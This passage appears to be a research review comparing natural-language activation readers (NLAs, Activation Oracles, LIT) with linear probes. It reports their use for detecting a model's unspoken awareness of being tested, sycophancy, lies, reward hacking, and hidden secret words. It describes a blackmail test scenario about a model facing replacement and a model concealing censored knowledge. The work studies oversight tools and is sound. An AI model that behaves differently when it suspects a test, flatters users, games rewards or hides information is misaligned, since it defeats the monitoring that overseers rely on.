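The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but never the idea of a reward model. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have known which layer to read.

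### Awareness of being tested

A safety test tells us little if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without writing so. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so and didn't mention any suspicion, yet an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

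To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and produced a description for each token. A grading model checked the descriptions for references to a test or benchmark and flagged the whole transcript if it found one in any description. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

As a baseline for ordinary use, the method was run on 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its programming tool, Claude Code. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

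The 5% threshold is imprecise. Two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Small grading errors are also magnified because one flagged description marks a whole transcript. If the grading model wrongly flagged one description in 1,200, that alone would mark about 4% of transcripts.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes that it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure moves when that belief should change:

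- Evaluation transcripts should score higher than ordinary use, and overall they did.
- Steering towards awareness of testing should raise the measure, and steering away from it should lower it. Both happened on all six evaluations they sampled.
- More realistic prompts should lower it. The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations, for instance turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who has just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise.

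Together, these checks make it likely that the descriptions track something related to tests. They don't establish whether that something is a belief, since some flagged descriptions mention only a question's resemblance to one from a named benchmark. The steering check is also weak evidence of belief, because steering adds a representation of testing to the activations that the NLA then describes.

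On the blackmail scenario, the measure unexpectedly flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote about being tested. A sample of fifty tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand, but even the descriptions of tokens next to such remarks didn't mention testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

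The simplest alternative to the NLA is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. The researchers prefer the NLA because asking later lets the model draw conclusions it hadn't drawn while responding, and relies on it to answer honestly.

They also remark that linear probes might detect unspoken awareness. They already had most of such a probe, because they made their steering vectors by subtracting the activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt saying that the model is being tested. This is the difference-of-means recipe with a single pair of prompts. The dot product w·h of such a vector with the activations would give a score at every token without anyone having to write 50 descriptions, but the study doesn't report how well this score works. It might not work well, since linear probes weren't consistently better than chance in Donnelly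 and colleagues' test, though that test used a smaller model and a different definition of awareness.

### Which findings needed a sentence

The cases differ in what a classic probe would have lacked:

| What was missing | Cases |
|---|---|
| A label that someone knew to look for | Secret words, the topic of harmful fine-tuning, the supposedly Russian user |
| A way to express several connected parts | The encoded instruction, the ignored tool result, the attempt to mislead a grader, habits as known reward-model biases |
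| Nothing, once someone had named the property | The user's gender, evaluation awareness, personas chosen from a list |

The labels in the first row are only a word or two long, so a single-token readout could in principle have produced them too, even though unknown labels are the usual argument for open-ended probes. The lens did far worse than the oracle on secret words, but ADL, which includes a lens, did best on average in the second audit of fine-tuned models.

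The best evidence for answers in sentences comes from findings with several connected parts, but only two of these findings include a controlled comparison. On the encoded instruction, an agent using logit-lens tokens came within 7 points of the oracle. The difference was clearer in the auditing game, where the sparse autoencoder showed the individual habits but only the NLA supplied the idea that connected them.

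## Accuracy when both kinds of probe face the same question

When a question has one short answer, being able to write sentences is no advantage, so researchers can compare the two kinds of probe on accuracy alone. Pan and colleagues did this by testing LIT, Patchscopes and a linear probe on six kinds of fact. For example, the target model reads "the World Cup winner Italy", and the probe has to give Italy's currency from the activations on that phrase. LIT and Patchscopes can write up to 20 tokens, while the linear probe picks from the labels in its training data. The accuracy for LIT and Patchscopes is an average over the first 15 layers.

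| Fact to extract | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 24.3% | 86.9% |
| Food's country | 5.1% | 36.2% | 68.9% |
| Athlete's position | 75.9% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8% | 28.9% | 90.4% |
| Product's company | 58.9% | 28.0% | 71.5% |
| Star's constellation | 17.5% | 24.6% | 39.2% |
| Mean | 38.2% | 32.2% | 70.4% |

LIT beats the linear probes by 32 points on average, although none of the six questions appears in its training data and each probe was trained on examples of its own task. The linear probe leads only on athletes' positions, by almost 11 points. Its margin of error there is 9 points, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

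A larger problem with the average lead is that the linear probes were very probably fitted to a different model. Pan and colleagues ran LIT and Patchscopes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but copied the linear-probe figures from the Patchscopes paper, which first appeared in January 2024, three months before Meta released Llama 3. Models differ in which facts they encode and in which layers encode them, so some unknown part of the 32 points may come from the difference in models. A fair test would fit new probes to Llama-3's activations. The comparison between LIT and Patchscopes doesn't have this problem.

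The variation in the probe's results also suggests a shortage of training examples. A few positions cover most athletes, so each label can have many examples. Each currency has far fewer, and a probe trained without a Japanese example can't learn a direction for the yen.

### The same questions without activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering these questions requires activations. They gave a model the phrase and the question as ordinary text, and compared its answers with those of LIT readers they had trained. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, each serving as both target and reader.

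| Fact | Llama-3: LIT | Llama-3: text only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
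| Mean | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

On average, the model without activations did as well as LIT on Llama-3 and better on Ministral. LIT was significantly better with both models only on athletes' positions, and with Ministral the difference was just two points. The linear probe also did best on positions, which might mean that activations represent them unusually clearly. But LIT's fine-tuning could also have made the reader better at giving short answers, which would help it against a model without this training.

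Answering one of these questions requires recovering the subject of the phrase and knowing the fact. The text-only model is given the subject. On Llama-3, it names the right currency 82% of the time, compared with 79% for LIT, which works from activations, so very little accuracy is lost in recovering the country. Li and colleagues conclude that a test like this can show whether the target model has removed information about its input, but not whether it has added knowledge of its own.

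Pan and colleagues' table is therefore good evidence that LIT can recover a subject from activations and answer new questions about it, and that it does this far better than Patchscopes. The table doesn't show that the target model had retrieved the euro when it processed "Italy", because the reader model could have supplied the currency itself, perhaps after recovering the input text (text inversion).

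This also makes the comparison with the linear probe uneven. The probe uses only the activation and its training labels, so it must either extract the currency from the activation or learn which countries go with which currency. Correct answers from the probe for countries outside its training set would be better evidence that the target represents currencies than a correct answer from LIT. The probe's low scores are hard to interpret, though, because too few training examples would also produce them.

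Pan and colleagues compared a reader, LIT, with a linear method for controlling bias, a setting where general knowledge alone can't produce the result. They used each method to modify Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then measured how differently the model rates pairs of sentences that are identical except for a stereotype. The average difference in log-likelihood was 4.05 before any change. LIT's gradients reduced it to 3.70, while a method based on a linear bias direction increased it to 4.38. Pan and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't represent bias linearly. However, the two methods had almost the same effect on the share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, which fell from 64.3% to 60.9% with LIT and 61.5% with the linear method.

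### Held-out classification

Linear probes are naturally suited to yes/no properties. Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation Oracles on seven classification datasets held out of training, including ones about the topic of a news article and the language of a text. The oracle received a question in words and a single activation from just before the end of the text.

The oracles did better than untrained copies of the same models and better than readers trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions. Karvonen and colleagues expected the second result, because those questions include no classification. Their main comparison doesn't include a trained linear probe, the standard tool, so it shows that an oracle can classify by properties it wasn't trained on, but not whether it does so as well as a probe. Labels for topic and language are easy to obtain, so a linear probe would probably have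 been a strong baseline.

### Identification and discrimination

Chalnev tested an early version of the NLA against linear probes. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better, as Denamganaï reports. Chalnev took the retrieval score mainly as a sign that the training loop worked, and didn't consider it evidence that the descriptions were good.

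Both results can hold at once. Suppose there are 1,000 texts, each about a different subject, and half of them contain a lie. A description that names only the subject would identify every activation, but someone using it to find the lies would be right half the time. A good lie probe would find all the lies, though it couldn't tell two honest texts apart.

Denamganaï calls the ability to pick out the right activation identification, and the ability to separate a true description of an activation from a false one discrimination. The tests of both use the NLA's reconstructor R as the judge. It turns a candidate description c into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between that vector and the real activation h:

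s(c, h) = cos(R(c), h)

The true description c₀ competes against K rivals, and the result is the share of them that it outscores, averaged over conversations:

accuracy = average over h of (1/K) Σₖ [s(c₀, h) > s(cₖ, h)]

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so guessing gives 50%. The accuracy measures identification when the rivals are descriptions of other activations, and discrimination when they are copies of c₀ with a claim changed.

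Denamganaï used 40 real conversations, each with up to eight rivals, and the same NLA as in the paraphrase test. Another model wrote the altered copies, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", and a judge model confirmed that the meaning had changed.

| Rivals | Share outscored by the true description |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of other activations | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Copies with one claim changed | 60.2% |
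| Copies with one word swapped mechanically | 48% to 51% |

The 60.2% comes from 35 conversations and has a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so it could be chance. The mechanical swaps replace a word without ensuring that the claim becomes false, and all six versions scored at chance. This suggests that the reconstructor does respond to truth, if only weakly.

The angles explain why the effect is so small. The reconstruction is typically 22 degrees away from the real activation to begin with. Changing one word turns it by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. If we treat these angles as the short sides of a right triangle, the new error is

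√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

This matches the average increase of 0.06 degrees that Denamganaï measured for a false claim. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees, so the reconstructor penalises rewording more than a false claim.

The small difference in cosine between a description that says "trademark" and one that says "copyright" matters mostly for training, since a reader can tell the words apart without it. If the verbalizer had written "copyright" during training, its reward would have been almost the same, so training did little to make it get that detail right.

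The test has to assume that the NLA's original description is true, and counts a rival description as false when its new content doesn't appear in the conversation. Anyone with the transcript could check such claims without an NLA. Claims about what the model plans or intends, which would matter more to an auditor, remain untested. The cosine may also be a poor measure. A small trained probe on the reconstructor's output separated original descriptions from cosmetically altered ones with an accuracy score of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the cosine. Denamganaï has not yet tried that probe on false claims.

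An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï also describes, supports the same conclusion. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the example descriptions used for the warm start, which were ordinary for one NLA and deliberately implausible for the other.

| Warm start | Final variance explained | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
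| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructs activations almost as well as the ordinary one but makes about a tenth as many plausible claims. Further training improved the ordinary NLA's reconstructions but also made its claims less plausible. A language model judged plausibility, and we don't know how reliable it was. Even the ordinary NLA scored low, which suggests that either the judge was strict or the descriptions were poor, but strictness alone wouldn't explain the fall from 21%.

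### Detecting unspoken awareness of a test

The most direct comparison is the one by Donnelly and colleagues, in which linear probes, the Jacobian lens and an Activation Oracle had to predict the target's section sign on the same conversations. No method was reliable overall, but the scores on individual benchmarks differ a lot. These are AUROC values just before the model starts to reason:

| Benchmark | Best linear probe | Best Jacobian lens readout | Best oracle readout |
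|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (evaluation awareness) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (evaluation awareness) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The linear probe is much more accurate than the oracle on real conversations but much less accurate on EvalAwareBench. No method beats chance on Triggers. The lens, which needs no labelled examples, has the highest median accuracy.

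These medians overstate the accuracy of all three methods. Each column shows the readout with the best median out of 10 probes, 22 lens readouts or 18 oracle readouts, and the researchers picked it using the same four benchmarks. BBH is also a poor test of awareness because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle. The oracle then ranks above the probe, so the order of those two depends on BBH.

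Donnelly and colleagues also measured how much the oracle's training contributed by switching off its adapter, so that the plain base model read the same activations. The best of the base model's 18 readouts had a median of 0.580, compared with 0.632 for the oracle.

Since the oracle only had to choose between two words, this test doesn't measure what it might have revealed in a longer answer.

### Detecting sycophancy, lies and reward hacking

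*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compares an oracle with several other monitors on five kinds of unwanted behaviour in Qwen3.6-27B. In the largest test, the model judges whether someone behaved badly, and the monitor must detect whether the user's stated opinion changed the verdict. One question was about not tipping for a takeaway order. When the user gave no opinion, the model said in 14 of 15 samples that the person wasn't in the wrong. When the user said the person was in the wrong, the model agreed in 4 of 5. The monitor is given only one conversation, so it can't compare the two verdicts.

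The other tests cover wrong answers given under a harmful pretext, cheating on programming tasks, false claims to be human or to have run code, and estimates that shift with the model's values.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer (the target trained to answer questions about itself in a separate role) | 0.907 |
| Target trained to be more honest, then asked | 0.864 |
| Another language model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
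| Activation Oracle | 0.796 |
| Target asked directly, with no extra training | 0.776 |

On average across the five tests, the oracle is only slightly better than asking the target model, and worse than a model that reads the transcript but not the activations. This average weights the tests equally, even though the cheating test has only 40 items and the sycophancy test has 1,500.

The comparison doesn't include a linear probe. One would have been easy to add for sycophancy, because the 1,500 labelled cases could be split into training and test sets. Training on cases from the same test would give the probe an advantage that none of the listed methods had, since all five tests were new to the observer.

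All these scores come from the probabilities that each method gives to fixed answers, as with the oracle in the previous test. When the observer instead reasoned in writing and then stated a probability, its mean AUROC was 0.823, even after extra training in reasoning. The researchers think the lower score is mainly due to the answer format, because a written probability such as 20% is coarser than the model's internal probabilities and so ranks cases less finely. They didn't evaluate the observer's free-form answers.

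### Labels, known properties and shifts in the data

Linear probes do best when the user knows the property in advance and has enough labeled examples of it. In earlier work on Llama-3.3-70B that Denamganaï reviews, probes trained on simple pairs of honest and deceptive statements separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. Where labels are scarce, a natural-language probe may be the only option. On PersonaQA, a test of invented facts about fictional people, many attributes occurred only three to five times, so Karvonen and colleagues had too little data to train a linear probe.

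A probe that works on its own data may not work on new data. The lie probes on Llama-3.3-70B also responded to text that was merely about deception. In Donnelly and colleagues' study, one difference-of-means direction came from pairs of prompts that state whether the model is being tested. It scored 0.931 on BBH but between 0.44 and 0.50 on the other three benchmarks, no better than guessing. The best probe was trained on reasoning in which the model itself had mentioned a test, which was closer to the awareness the probe had to detect.

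The same difference-of-means direction was a poor detector of the behaviour but steered it strongly. When Donnelly and colleagues used it to push the model towards evaluation, the share of HarmBench answers with the section sign rose from 5.0% to 40.8%. Pushing the other way reduced the share to 0.2%.

Readers can answer questions about a new property without new labels, as LIT did with the six kinds of fact and the oracles did with the seven classification datasets. But they do better close to their training data. The oracle that came fourth on the five oversight tests had been trained to predict behaviour, and it was the most accurate method on 489 multiple-choice questions about how Qwen3.6-27B would respond to a prompt. It scored 71%, compared with 63% for the observer and 48% for a large external model.

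Changing the target model can reduce a reader's accuracy more than changing the question. When Li and colleagues used LIT to train Ministral to read Llama-3's activations, its accuracy on the six kinds of fact was between 0% and 20%. When Llama-3 read its own activations, accuracy was between 41% and 84%.

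## Whether an answer comes from the activations

A reader model can answer correctly while using little information from the target's activations. On the six kinds of fact in the accuracy tests, a model that read only the text did as well as LIT. An investigator who wants to learn about the target therefore needs to know where the reader's answers come from.

### Four sources of a correct answer

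Suppose researchers train a target model on invented documents about Marta Nowak, a woman from Peru. They run the target on "My name is Marta Nowak and I am writing from Lisbon", and pass the activations to a reader trained without those documents. They then ask the reader, "Is this person from Chile or from another country?" In this example, each possible source of information leads to a different answer:

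| Source | Answer |
|---|---|
| The target's own processing, which recalled the documents at the name | Peru |
| The input text, recovered from the activations | Portugal |
| The reader's world knowledge, applied to the recovered name | Poland |
| A cue in the question | Chile |

Only "Peru" gives the researchers information that isn't in the prompt. Li and colleagues are interested in what they call privileged information, which an investigator can get from a model's internal states but not from its input or from ordinary prompting. A reader that answers "Portugal" has also extracted something from the activations, but the researchers could have gotten it from the prompt without a probe.

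Most tests don't distinguish the four answers. If Marta came from Poland, the prompt mentioned Warsaw, and the question was whether she is Polish, every source would give the same answer. A reader that ignored the activations would score as well as one that interpreted them perfectly. An answer can also combine sources, as when a reader recovers the word "Italy" from the activations and supplies the euro from its own knowledge.

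### Control tasks for classic probes

Classic probes have an older form of this problem, since a flexible enough probe can learn the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to expose this. Suppose a probe has to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, the researchers give each word a random label and use the same label wherever the word appears. The target model can't have encoded these labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scored 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones would have a selectivity of 5 points, and memorisation could explain most of its success.

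Random labels can't establish whether a reader model's answer comes from the activations. They measure how much a probe can memorise from its training set, but LIT and the oracles answer questions that aren't in theirs. A reader learned about currencies and Polish surnames in pretraining, before it received any activations, so relabelling its later training data wouldn't remove that knowledge.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry most that an NLA's verbalizer could infer more than the activation encodes and describe structure that isn't there. They can't determine which part of an activation led to a given description, whereas a linear probe's score w·h can be split into the contributions of individual coordinates.

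An equivalent control for a reader model has to randomise the facts instead of the labels. The target model must have information that the reader lacks and can't guess.

### Answering from recovered text

Li and colleagues first tested whether text inversion could account for LIT's accuracy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages from a collection of web search results. They then applied this inversion model to the phrases in the fact-extraction test. An ordinary Llama model received the reconstructed text and the question, but no activations.

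| Fact | LIT, reading layer 15 | Ordinary Llama, reading the recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Food's country | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Mean | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The two-step method does about as well as LIT on average, although all its information must pass through a reconstructed text. LIT is better on both questions about athletes, which contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that inversion always does better when LIT reads a single layer. They suggest that the scoring favours LIT, because an answer must appear within 20 tokens and an ordinary model may use these up on an introduction. But a Llama model fine-tuned on a text version of Pan and colleagues' questions, which should have taught it to answer briefly, averaged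 only 0.54 on the same recovered texts.

The activations contain enough of the text to produce scores like LIT's, so these questions can't show whether LIT interprets the target's processing or recovers its input through inversion. Inversion is harder with fewer activations, but still possible. When the researchers inverted only the last token's activation, using a smaller model, T5-Base, an ordinary Llama still answered about 30% of the questions correctly from the resulting text.

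### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of invented people, to separate the target's knowledge from its input. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. The researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies and interviews containing these facts. In the test, the target processes a person's name, and the reader has to state the attributes from the activations. The reader's training doesn't include the biographies.

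Anyone could get most of these facts by asking the target, so they aren't privileged in the strict sense. They are useful for testing because the researchers know the right answers and can control whether the reader could guess them. In the original version, the attributes fit the names, much as a Polish surname suggests Poland. The shuffled version assigns the same attributes to people at random, and the fantasy version uses made-up names and attributes.

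| Version | LIT, country only | LIT, average of six attributes | Text-only model, average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 33% | 15% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's answers about these people were evidently guesses based on their names. On the original version, LIT scored twice as high as a model that receives only text, which on its own would suggest that it reads the target's memory. But after shuffling, when the target had just as many facts to recall, LIT lost nearly all of its accuracy. Its answers for the shuffled target scored higher when Li and colleagues compared them with the original facts instead.

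Patchscopes still had an accuracy of 24% on sports and 27% on board games after shuffling, but this probably doesn't reflect knowledge of the people. Patchscopes inserts each activation at every layer of the reader and accepts the result if any of the 32 outputs contains the answer. Since there are only a few well-known sports and board games, 32 attempts will often include the right one by luck.

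The reader may have extracted the right information but scored zero on the fantasy version because it could not name countries and foods it had never encountered. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the reader on fantasy biographies too, using a larger set of 200 people with at most ten possible values for each attribute. LIT's average accuracy rose from 0% to 24%.

They then kept the same reader and replaced the target with one that had never been trained on the fantasy people. A reader that relied on the target's knowledge should now have done much worse, but LIT averaged 27%, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference. Part of both scores may be guessing, since a reader that has learned a list of ten values and picks one at random is right 10% of the time.

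All these results are for LIT and Patchscopes on models of about 8 billion parameters. They also don't show whether the reader failed to extract the target's knowledge or whether the activations at a name barely contain it. A linear probe, which has no world knowledge of its own, averaged only 25% on the larger fantasy set.

### Activation Oracles on PersonaQA

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with their oracles. The original dataset isn't public, so they built their own shuffled version with 100 people and generated 500 biographies and interviews for each. The target received only a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva". Each oracle had been trained on activations from the original model, which had not yet learned about these people.

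On this test, the full oracle reached about 14% on the open-weight models, up from 5% with no training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The names no longer predict the attributes, so guessing from a name like Silva wouldn't help. World knowledge helps only to the extent that some answers, such as pizza, are common.

The untrained reader is an imperfect baseline, because training also teaches an oracle to answer briefly and perhaps to choose common answers. A better baseline would be to give the trained oracle activations from the wrong person, since it would keep these advantages. A second version of the test reduces the problem by offering two options for each attribute. The oracles clearly beat both Patchscopes and readers trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions in this version too, on all four models. Some of the target's knowledge therefore probably reaches the answers.

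Whether 14% is a good result depends on how much of this knowledge the activations contain. A linear probe would give a rough upper limit, but this dataset is too small to train one. Karvonen and colleagues point to the 25% that a probe reached on the related fantasy set. If the limit were similar here, the oracles would have recovered more than half of what was available. But that probe read a different model's activations about different people, and the Haiku oracle's 35% is already higher than the probe's 25%.

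The fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but scored near chance on yes/no versions of the questions, so their activations may not represent the facts very robustly. Given the gap between 80% and 14%, an auditor would also learn far more of these facts by asking the target directly, at least when the model has no reason to conceal them.

The secret-word models provide stronger evidence for the oracles, because those targets conceal the answer. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 21% of the time, although neither the prompt nor the oracle's training revealed which word a given target was hiding.

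### Safety tasks that the nearby text can't solve

PersonaQA and the secret-word tests use models fine-tuned for the purpose. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* instead tested the released oracle for Qwen3-32B on the unmodified model as it reasoned through problems. The paper uses several tasks designed so that the words near the activations don't contain the answer.

One task was to detect that a puzzle lacks information. The target received either a complete problem, such as one that includes a swimming pool's length and width, or a version without those measurements. The oracle received activations from 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that don't reveal which version the target had. In a further condition, the target worked on the incomplete problem, but the researchers inserted the exact words from the complete run at the point where they read the activations.

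| Condition | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|
| Complete problem | 59% |
| Incomplete problem | 78% |
| Incomplete problem, words copied from the complete run | 57% |

The difference between the first two rows, which alone would suggest that the oracle partly detects the target's confusion, disappears once the words are the same. The oracle then gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It correctly named the missing fact at most once. But the researchers didn't establish that the activations at those few tokens differ in a relevant way. If the target wasn't representing the missing width at "No, because it's a", no probe could have found it there.

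Another task was to detect sycophancy. The researchers selected about 200 moral dilemmas on which a hint about the user's opinion reliably changes the target's verdict. The target's reasoning then justifies the new verdict without mentioning the user. Given activations from the whole response, the oracle separated influenced from uninfluenced answers with an AUROC of only 0.60. A classic probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers measured it on its own training examples, so its higher score may reflect memorisation rather than usable information that the oracle missed.

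In a third task, the oracle had to give the number the target was about to write as the answer to an arithmetic problem. It replied "the number 10" or "value of 12" to problems with answers as different as −8369 and 138, and did no better on 1 + 1. The researchers didn't check whether the right number was among the oracle's next most likely answers.

### Reasons for backtracking

Reasoning models often stop and reconsider a step, and an auditor might want to know why. The same researchers collected 2,300 such moments from Qwen3-32B's work on arithmetic problems, choosing ones where the preceding text doesn't make the reason obvious. In one, the target gets −4006 and then writes "Wait, but let me verify the last step again." The oracle receives activations from the point where the target changes course, or just before it, and its task is to identify what the target is uncertain about or what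 it lacks.

About 10% of the oracle's answers were specific and correct. After the researchers removed those that a language model could have given from the preceding text, about 100 remained, or 4% of the total. A language model that read only the same few tokens got none of 181 cases right, so the oracle must sometimes have used information from outside those tokens. That information could still have come from earlier text, because attention carries it forward. When the language model also read the user's prompt, it got 51 answers right.

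The researchers then changed the earlier reasoning while keeping the tokens at the probed position identical. In one case, the target checks that 17 × 23 = 391 by writing it as (20 − 3)(20 + 3). In the edited version, it checks only the last digit. Both passages end with "Wait", and the activations come from that token. The oracle's answer for the original was that the model was exploring algebraic identities, while its answer for the edited version was that the model was unsure about the digits beyond the last one.

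This is the right change. In 15 such cases, the oracle changed its answer correctly in eight, kept its answer in five, and changed to a wrong one in two. In all eight successes, the new answer restated a keyword that appeared just before the probed tokens. That doesn't prove inversion, since a model often reconsiders because of something it has just written, but an auditor could have got the same answers by reading the last sentence.

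### Censored topics in Chinese models

In earlier work, the same researchers found that Qwen3 models have learned facts about topics censored in China but give false answers or refuse to discuss them. An oracle might reveal what the models leave out. This is difficult to test fairly because the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it has learned the same facts.

The researchers asked about three topics, with three questions on each, and counted how often the answer recognised that the model was withholding something:

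| Reader | Censorship detected |
|---|---|
| Oracle with activations | 5 of 9 |
| Oracle without activations | 7 of 9 |
| Ordinary Qwen3 with the conversation as text | 5 of 9 |

Nine answers are too few to rank the three, but they show that an oracle can reveal a censored fact without any input from the target. The oracle did so more readily without activations, and the researchers suspect that its training had weakened the restrictions Qwen3 normally follows. A user who asked about Tiananmen Square and got a detailed answer could easily think it came from the activations when it came from the oracle itself.

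### Tasks where the oracle did better

The oracle did better on tasks closer to its training. When choosing among four plausible reasons for a change of course, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that read the same tokens. There were only 15 questions, so the oracle's lead was about three questions.

The oracle also beat a text-only model at predicting tokens in the target's reasoning. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted tokens that are right with the share of correct tokens that are found. The oracle scored 0.38 on the next tokens and 0.45 on the previous ones, while the text-only model scored 0.30 and 0.20. The oracle's lead was larger for recovering earlier text, so this success measures how well it can invert activations.

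The most convincing result comes from a steering experiment, which added a small multiple of a "pirate" vector to the target's activations. This changed the target's reply so little that a language model reading it found nothing unusual. The oracle, however, described the target as adventurous and occupied with the mysteries of the sea. Neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned pirates, and the oracle was asked only whether the target was behaving strangely or what it was thinking about, so it must have used the activations.

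This may also explain why oracles do well on models with trained secrets. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can shift the activations in a fairly constant direction, as a steering vector does. If so, success on secret-word models is good evidence that oracles detect such shifts, but weaker evidence that they can follow an unmodified model's reasoning from one step to the next. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later version of the study, counts the results as evidence against the released oracles as general safety tools, but considers their limitations fixable.

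### Blind spots

An oracle can also fail to report information that the activations contain. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on activations from models that hide a secret word, such as "leaf". Oracles trained on a model with a particular secret were often worse at naming that word, although one would expect the training to help. They could still name other secret words.

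Where the effect was strongest, the oracle trained on the original, unmodified model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for those trained on models with the same secret. A linear probe applied to the oracle's own activations could still identify the word, so the oracle had encoded the information but did not state it. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from some of its middle layers partly restored the answer.

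One likely reason is that the secret left a trace in all the oracle's training activations but never helped it predict the correct answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Bersia and Gaintseva used one base model and five secret words, and the effect was smaller in targets trained to refuse questions about the secret. An auditor should still be careful about training an oracle on the suspect model itself. The target may represent a concept that the oracle doesn't mention.

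### Steering as evidence

Pan and colleagues accept that their reader may hallucinate, but give two reasons to trust it. First, they argue that a reader that made up its answers couldn't compete on tests with known answers. The text-only results undermine this argument for fact extraction, where a model can score well without any activations. Second, they note that researchers can use the reader to change the target's behaviour in a chosen direction, which should be impossible if its answers were unrelated to what the activations mean.

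The main test of whether an answer comes from the activations is the stereotype experiment, which uses sentence pairs from the CrowS-Pairs dataset. LIT's gradients reduced the average difference in log-likelihood within a pair to 3.70, while the method based on a linear bias direction increased it. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the target to prefer the unbiased sentences in a similar labelled dataset, reached 3.82. LIT's lead over that method is within the margin of error, but LIT used no labelled examples of bias. LIT would probably not have done so well if the reader's gradients were unrelated to how the target represents stereotypes.

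But a useful gradient doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose a reader's preference for "yes" over "no" when asked whether an activation is biased is

s(h) = w·h + b

where w is exactly the direction the target uses for bias. If w·h ranges from −5 to 5 and b is 20, the reader answers "yes" to every activation, biased or not. The gradient is still w, because b doesn't affect it, so steering works perfectly. Steering therefore tests whether the answer changes in the right direction when the activation changes, but not whether the answer to a particular activation is right. The CrowS-Pairs result is also an average over many activations, in which individual errors can cancel out.

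Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on NLA descriptions, using a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally rhymes this with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then turned the edit into a steering vector, as in the experiment on rewards for even numbers.

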